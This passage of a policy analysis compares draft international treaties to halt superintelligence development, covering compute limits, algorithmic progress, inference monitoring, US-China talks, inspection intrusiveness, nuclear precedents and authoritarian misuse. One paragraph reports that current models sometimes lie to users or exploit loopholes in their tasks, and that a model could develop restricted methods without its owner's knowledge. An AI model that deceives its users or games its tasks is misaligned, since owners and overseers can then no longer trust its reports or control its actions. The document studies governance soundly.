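MIRI's limit of 16 unregistered H100s gives less protection as algorithms improve. The table shows how many H100s could in future match the work that 16 can do today, and how long 16 would need to match a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today. It uses the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Scher and colleagues take from past trends, and also a sixfold gain because the future rate is uncertain.

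| Years from now | H100s that could match 16 today, threefold gain | The same, sixfold gain | Time 16 H100s would need, threefold gain | The same, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 27 days | 3 days |

To keep the same protection after one year of threefold gains, the international body would have to register every cluster of more than five H100s. Five of these chips cost around $160,000 at MIRI's 2025 price, which many small companies and some individuals could afford. After four years of such gains, the threshold would fall to a fifth of an H100. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so one or two home computers could then reach the threshold. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could monitor consumer computers and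 think it would be wrong to try.

The calculation may overstate what home computers could do, because it assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones and that a PC has enough memory for the model.

It also assumes that research continues at its old pace, which MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent. Aaron Scher's speculative guess is that research under a ban would run at 1 to 10 percent of its old pace. If progress slowed by the same amount, the cluster would take 10 to 100 years, rather than one, to shrink from 16 H100s to about five. But progress might slow less than research does, because a few talented people could produce a large share of the important ideas.

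A halt lasting decades therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is much harder to verify than the number of chips. Drafts without such a ban would have to keep lowering their compute limits. Aguirre's agency could do this for a while because its initial limit would be high. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years. If it fell sixfold each year, this would take less than four years.

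Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden advances than steady ones. If efficiency tripled every year, governments would have plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable. A discovery on the scale of the transformer could leave them little warning. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far less computing power from the start, and MIRI's agreement would not be robust to it.

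Members of the November agreement would hold a review conference every three years, compared with every five for the Biological Weapons Convention. At the old pace of research, algorithms would become 27 times more efficient between two conferences. The director-general could change the numerical limits in the meantime, subject to the council, but the conference may be the other members' only chance to discuss whether limits on training are still the right approach. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter.

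### When running a model becomes the danger

MIRI's limits apply mainly to training, so they work only if people cannot bring superintelligence much closer by running existing models. MIRI cautiously judged in August 2025 that people could not do this, and the November agreement repeated that judgement unchanged.

There were already reasons for doubt. Scher and colleagues mention that large technology companies claimed AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code, and that forecasters' median dates for automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Governments negotiating a treaty now would have to make a new judgement, testing current models before deciding which ones people could keep using.

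Article XIII does not clearly provide for testing older models. As MIRI summarises it, the CTB may test new models to update the training limits. But during a halt, the most capable models would probably be old ones, trained above 10^24 FLOP before the agreement took effect. MIRI's draft would let people keep using these models, and each month of delay before the agreement takes effect could add more capable ones.

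Developers can also get better results from a model without training it further. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, improve their answers by doing more computation on each question. This computation is inference, so it does not count towards MIRI's training limits. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that their plan may depend too much on the current way of developing AI. Aguirre's example in Keep the Future Human would limit inference to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, so it would affect only the largest operators.

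The research ban presumably already forbids a company to use a model to design a better training method, but violations would be hard to detect. A power sensor would show that the chips were doing inference, which is legal, but not whether the model was helping a pupil with homework or inventing a training algorithm. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read what users asked and what the model answered, which is the main reason controls on inference would be more invasive.

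Many AI companies already scan conversations for signs that a user wants to make a biological weapon, and they could look for restricted AI research in the same way. MIRI does not know whether the existing scans are comprehensive or whether they would become less reliable with more capable models. A company would also be a poor judge of its own researchers. Openly released models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can run them on private chips with no company scanning the conversations. A small group with sixteen H100s could use a very large model for research without appearing on any register.

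Monitoring training would still be useful, because an AI system that proposed new methods would need chips to test them, just as human researchers do. The need for chips is a much smaller obstacle for methods that can be tested on only a few, and those methods are also the most likely to make small clusters dangerous.

A model might also break the rules without its owner's knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. If a company asked a model to make its software run faster, the model could develop a restricted method. The company could report the accidental discovery only if it noticed what the model had done.

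The switch-off rule in Article VII could end the everyday AI services that the agreement is supposed to preserve, because MIRI applies it to prohibited research as well as training. If models became good enough at AI research, inspectors might be unable to verify that a chip running one wasn't being used for prohibited research, and on a strict reading the owner would have to switch the chip off. Losing those services would also remove one of governments' main reasons for joining.

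Governments could go further and dismantle the chips and their factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others much more time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips because they thought inspectors could verify how the chips were used and because existing models are valuable. That choice would be harder to defend if ordinary inference became dangerous.

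### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks, but their announcements up to November 2026 are far from a halt. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' wording. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks concern the kind of system MIRI wants to ban.

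On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

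The military understanding resembles the joint declaration in stage 1 of Appendix C, and the incident channel resembles the secure communications in stage 2. The joint declaration would build on a 2024 agreement between the two countries to restrict AI control of nuclear weapons. But the announced commitments do not include declarations of chips, advance notice of training runs or any limit on training, all of which monitoring would need.

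Trump has also rejected international controls in general. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day he met Xi, he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". Even the least demanding of the six drafts would require the kind of regulation he opposes.

China is more interested in global rules, but the rules it favours could make a halt harder to enforce. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but he also promotes open-source AI. He has proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. These projects would help poorer countries catch up, but they would also spread capable models to many more owners, who could keep their copies if a treaty came later.

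Chip sales are another obstacle, and possibly something to bargain with. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Members of the November agreement could normally trade chips with one another, so China could gain legal access to more American chips by accepting inspections. The United States would have to give up a restriction it uses to protect its lead.

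Most support for a ban comes from outside these talks. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The British and American bills for a ban are not yet government policy.

MIRI replies that governments often lack the will for a policy until events suddenly change their minds. It suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a popular movement could do this for AI. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also says that political will might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that frontier AI's dependence on scarce chips provides significant leverage. It is less hopeful about international restraint than about national regulation.

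If governments wait for such an event, monitoring will probably be harder by then. More models would be able to do research, efficient methods would be more widely known, and a smaller cluster of chips would be enough to use them. Governments could reduce this risk by preparing in ways that don't commit them to a halt, such as keeping their own register of AI chips. The next Trump-Xi meeting should take place at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Exchanging data-centre locations would be a small addition to the existing dialogue and would give each side a first list to check.

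## How intrusive is each draft, and compared with what?

Two governments that exchange the addresses of their largest data centres reveal little that satellite images don't already show. All six drafts would be much more intrusive, but they differ in whom they would affect. MIRI's texts would send inspectors to check a university's AI chips, but would not interfere with people who run existing models at home. The 2023 compute-cap treaty would regulate those people, though it might never send inspectors to the university.

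A monitoring rule can be intrusive because it covers many people, reveals a lot about each of them, or never stops. Its intrusiveness also depends on who receives the information, whether a government can refuse to provide it, and whether anyone watches individuals as well as buildings. The scores below are rough judgements on these six measures, based on the written rules. In the refusal column, a high score means a government would find it hard to keep foreign monitors out. "Silent" means the draft has no rule.

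| Draft | Who is covered | What it reveals | How continuous | Who receives it | Difficulty of refusing | Individuals watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty, Miotti | High: developers and users of mid-sized models | Medium: hardware and safeguards | Silent | Low: mostly the home government | Low: no foreign access yet | Medium: suspects |
| *A Narrow Path*, with the licences of ControlAI | Medium: data centres, cloud companies, licensed developers | Medium: hardware, customers, risk plans | Medium: standing duties under a licence | Low: the national regulator | Low: no international body in Phase 0 | Medium: cloud customers |
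| Keep the Future Human, Aguirre | Low: large training runs and clusters | Low: amounts of computation, with more for risky systems | Medium, later high: quarterly, then automatic | Medium: the regulator, later an agency | Low, later high: chips need permission to run | Low |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Medium: developers above a threshold, cloud customers | High: the model's inner workings, security, management | Medium: tests at intervals | Medium: safety institutes and private auditors | Silent | Medium: cloud customers, staff of audited companies |
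| Book draft, MIRI | High: clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, researchers | High: code, data, checkpoints | High: continuous | Medium: the ISIA | High: a majority vote can order an inspection | High: employment and whereabouts |
| November agreement, Scher and colleagues | High: the same | High: the same | High: continuous | High: the CTB, the United States and China | Low for those two at undeclared sites, high for others | High: employment |

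Which draft is most intrusive depends on the measure. The 2023 treaty probably covers the most people, because it regulates anyone who uses a model trained with more than 10^21 FLOP, but it would reveal little about most of them. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty applies to far fewer people, but its auditors would learn much more about each one. Aguirre's meters would eventually count operations all the time, but a year of those counts may reveal less than a visitor could learn by reading the training code for an hour.

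Which of MIRI's two texts is more intrusive depends on who is being monitored. A researcher would probably prefer the November agreement, because it drops the tracking of whereabouts. India's defence ministry would probably prefer the book draft, because under the November agreement the CTB would pass everything it learned to the United States and China.

These scores leave out the search for hidden chips, which would bring inspectors to people who own no chips. The plan by Scher and colleagues includes interviews with cooling technicians and hardware vendors, and undercover officers who pretend to buy or sell chips. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use about as much power as a large data centre and somebody could have secretly converted one.

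### From a hobbyist to a military base

The next table applies the drafts to five examples. "Registered" means an authority has a record of the hardware or its use, and "inspected" means somebody checks the site, the model or the organisation.

| Example | 2023 treaty | *A Narrow Path* | Keep the Future Human | Conditional treaty | Book draft | November agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with four gaming GPUs | Untouched as an owner, regulated as a user | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched, though sales may be recorded | Untouched, apart from notice of sales | The same, with possible location tracking |
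| University with 64 H100s | Registered, if 64 chips are a "large concentration" | Registered, if its chips exceed the speed limit | Untouched | Purchases registered; inspected if it trains above the threshold | Registered and inspected | Registered and inspected |
| Frontier laboratory | Regulated, perhaps inspected | Registered and inspected | Registered; inspected for its strongest systems | Inspected | Inspected; staff personally monitored | Inspected; staff personally monitored |
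| Military data centre | Registered | Depends on national law | Registered, if national law covers it | Inspected above the threshold, unless exempt | Registered; inspected by gentler methods | Registered; less access for foreign inspectors |
| Former capabilities researcher | Untouched unless suspected | Untouched unless suspected | Untouched | Untouched | Personally monitored | Personally monitored |

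If one H100 equals three to ten consumer PCs, the hobbyist's four cards equal 0.4 to 1.3 H100s. They would need three to ten months of non-stop training to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins under MIRI's draft, so there is little reason to monitor them under that draft.

Miotti's 2023 treaty is stricter with the hobbyist than MIRI's draft because it covers the use of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, has about 120 billion parameters. They take up roughly 60 gigabytes in a 4-bit format, so the model fits on four graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training exceeded the 2023 treaty's upper limit, even after conversion to 32-bit operations, which would make possession alone illegal. MIRI's draft would let the hobbyist keep using it. For a smaller model trained with 10^23 FLOP, the 2023 treaty would require the hobbyist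 to show that they followed safeguards. It has no method of checking this, and searching home computers would be more invasive than anything else in its text.

The November plan might still reveal where the hobbyist lives. From the first day, any AI chip that received a performance or security update would also have to get location tracking, and graphics processors count as AI chips under the agreement. Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose the security fixes. Scher and colleagues probably mean data-centre chips, since they list location tracking as useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents but not for single chips.

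MIRI includes the university's 64 H100s because they could pass 10^24 FLOP in six months. The chips draw about 45 kilowatts, too little to stand out in a satellite image, so officials would have to rely on purchase records. Scher and colleagues expect these to be easy to get from universities. The chips would then move to a shared facility under continuous monitoring, even if the university used them only for climate simulations. Under Aguirre's plan, the university could train a single model for almost five years before it had to report anything.

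All six drafts would affect a frontier laboratory, so they differ mainly in who learns its secrets. Under ControlAI's licences, its own government would learn them. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty adds private auditors, and the November agreement adds inspectors from a rival power.

Military sites would face less intrusive monitoring than their computing capacity justifies. The 2023 treaty covers military systems but leaves foreign access to later negotiation. MIRI's texts allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, so foreign inspectors could have more access to the university's 64 chips than to a military base with thousands, although the base would be far more useful for a secret training run.

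Only MIRI's texts provide for monitoring capabilities researchers who have left the field. These researchers have no chips or buildings to inspect, so the monitoring has to focus on the people themselves.

### Nuclear and missile inspections

States have accepted intrusive inspections before, mostly to control nuclear weapons or keep nuclear plants safe.

| Regime | Where inspectors go | How often | Main limit |
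|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | More than 700 declared nuclear facilities | Regular visits, with cameras and sensors in between | The five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer |
| Additional Protocol to those safeguards, 1997 | Other places on nuclear sites, and locations where undeclared material might be | On 24 hours' notice, or two hours during another visit | The state can shield sensitive equipment and information |
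| New START, 2010 | American and Russian bases for long-range nuclear weapons | Up to 18 visits a year | Declared sites only |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Listed missile sites, and the gates of one plant in each country | 20 short-notice visits a year at first; gates continuously for up to 13 years | Gate inspectors could not enter the plant |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Every commercial nuclear power plant | At least two resident inspectors | Only the plant's own government sends them |

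MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year, the same as the INF Treaty's first quota and close to New START's 18. Its 24-hour deadline matches the Additional Protocol's usual notice. But inspectors under the two missile treaties could visit only sites that the two sides had listed, while MIRI's could visit any suspected building. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows inspections of unlisted sites, but its members did not use that power for more than two decades.

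Registers, seals and cameras have close precedents in IAEA safeguards. AI inspectors would still have to be present more continuously, because computation leaves less evidence. Uranium is a physical material, so nuclear inspectors can weigh it and compare the total with the records. They can also take swabs that reveal traces of it long after it is gone. If someone trains a forbidden model at a data centre, sends a copy elsewhere and deletes the original, later inspectors may find only ordinary chips.

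Up to 30 INF Treaty inspectors lived beside each monitored plant, and they could learn a lot at the gate because missiles are large. MIRI accepts that similar monitoring around a data centre would provide only clues, such as its power use and network traffic.

The START I treaty of 1991 is a better precedent for chips that report on themselves. Each side gave the other almost all the telemetry from its missile tests, along with any equipment needed to play it back. But these data came from individual test flights, whereas a data centre would have to report all year.

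The daily presence of MIRI's auditors would not be unusual in itself. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have the same immediate access as regular employees, and an American slaughterhouse cannot operate without a federal inspector on site. Unlike these inspectors, MIRI's auditors might come from a foreign government, possibly that of a competitor.

IAEA inspectors may interview operators during some visits, and Scher and colleagues count 144 states that allow such visits. These interviews help inspectors understand a site and are a weak precedent for questioning people who have left the industry. The nuclear rules have no equivalent to tracking where those people are. There is also no close precedent for requiring an American company to get a Chinese inspector's signature before it starts a medical training run, or for an international list of permitted programming methods. MIRI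 says its rules for leaving the treaty, which require a state to give up its chips first, go beyond the withdrawal provisions it could readily find.

The nuclear rules on refusing inspectors are clearer than MIRI's. A state can object to a particular IAEA inspector, but if it keeps rejecting inspectors and obstructs inspections, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors. MIRI's draft could adopt this rule, although it would not force a determined government to cooperate. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after other states had supplied intelligence. North Korea refused and soon announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them.

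Scher and colleagues treat precedent as evidence that states can implement a measure, but not that the measure will work for AI. Even the inference that states can implement it needs some caution, because the five recognised nuclear powers never had to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, and China has never accepted foreign inspections of its nuclear forces.

### Why a state might refuse inspections

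*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) attributes that rarity to the risks of monitoring. A state will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival has done the same, so each must let the other see a good deal. But what an inspector sees may also help the rival plan an attack. If the least monitoring that would prove compliance exposes a state too much, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

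Article XII of MIRI's draft allows members to attack chip clusters in some cases, so a government worried about false accusations would fear that the draft's register gives possible attackers a target list. The strikes on Iran's two declared enrichment sites show that this fear is reasonable.

The danger is smaller for the largest data centres, because their owners cannot hide them. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines these sites need. A government would lose more by declaring a small cluster in an army headquarters, because a rival might not know the cluster is there.

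Inspectors could also learn what the army uses its chips for. A missile inspector can count launchers without learning how the army would use them in a war, but an AI inspector checking whether a chip is training a model may have to look at what the chip is computing, which could be codebreaking or battle planning. For such sites, Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that the two sides might find no acceptable level of monitoring.

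Some methods would reduce the intrusion. For example, slow connections between groups of chips hinder training without revealing what the chips are doing. The Additional Protocol's rules for protecting secrets could also help by letting the host cover unrelated equipment. But these methods give less certainty than full access, so they would suit governments that consider the danger smaller than MIRI does.

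The exposure is also unequal. The United States and China would receive everyone's data under the November agreement, and both could strike most other countries. A smaller state would reveal its chips to two powers that it could not threaten in return. The book draft would expose smaller states less, because the ISIA must generally protect state secrets and doesn't have to pass the whole register to those two powers.

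### Would the monitoring serve authoritarian governments?

A government that wanted to control how its people used computers, and did not care about superintelligence, would get much of what it needed from MIRI's texts. It would know who owned any substantial amount of AI computing power and could require them to keep it in monitored buildings. It would have a list of the country's AI experts, could follow their careers, and could stop them from publishing or teaching some of their ideas. International officials could change the definition of forbidden research without a vote in the national parliament.

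Citizens might also be expected to inform on one another. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders promote the reporting of hidden chips as "a patriotic or humanitarian duty". Officials could justify all this by citing a danger that nobody can see, and could keep doing so for as long as the halt lasted.

The government would give up much less. It could keep its data centres and its existing models, which may already be good enough to read citizens' messages. It could also keep developing AI for specific applications, and neither text excludes face recognition or other police uses. But a newspaper or human-rights group with more than 16 H100s would have to let officials monitor those chips.

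The November agreement would give an authoritarian government some reach abroad. Chinese officials could interview researchers in other member states, including a Chinese engineer who had fled to Canada, because the text has no exception for exiles. The researcher's "home state" may oversee the interview, but the agreement does not specify whether that means Canada or China.

The evidence for this charge comes partly from precedents that MIRI itself cites. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, to show that the agreement would build on existing powers. A critic could cite the same fact to show that democracies also use security powers against their own citizens. American agencies have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography, which protects private communication. These examples show that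 abuse is plausible, but not that an AI treaty would turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Democracies have accepted nuclear inspections for decades without becoming dictatorships, although those inspections concern far fewer people and much less private information.

MIRI replies that unchecked development is more dangerous to freedom, because the few people in charge of a controllable superintelligence could make their rule permanent. A halt would give societies time to decide who should control such a system. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could require a solution to the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions.

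Scher and colleagues offer little evidence for this comparison. Private companies do lead AI development today, and the public has little say in it. But Scher and colleagues give no source for their estimate that between one and ten people would control a superintelligence. Their scenario also requires someone to control the superintelligence, which they think is unlikely with current methods. If the developers failed to control it, the alternative to monitoring would be human extinction rather than dictatorship. That would be a stronger reason to accept the monitoring, but it depends on MIRI's argument about extinction. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible soon would see the drawbacks of the monitoring and very little benefit.

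The critics therefore have better evidence, but for a smaller harm. MIRI's reply persuades only people who already think superintelligence is a serious possibility, and even they need not accept every monitoring provision. Aguirre's plan, for example, would have governments monitor large clusters without tracking researchers, though better algorithms would then weaken the limits sooner. The November agreement already leaves out tracking people's whereabouts, which suggests that MIRI does not consider it essential.

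Scher and colleagues propose safeguards such as multilateral control and narrowly defined powers, but these would need to become specific rights. Neither of MIRI's texts lets monitored researchers see their files, complain to an independent body or leave the list after a set number of years. The asylum rules could help an engineer who exposed a secret project, but not a researcher whose government uses the treaty as an excuse to watch them.
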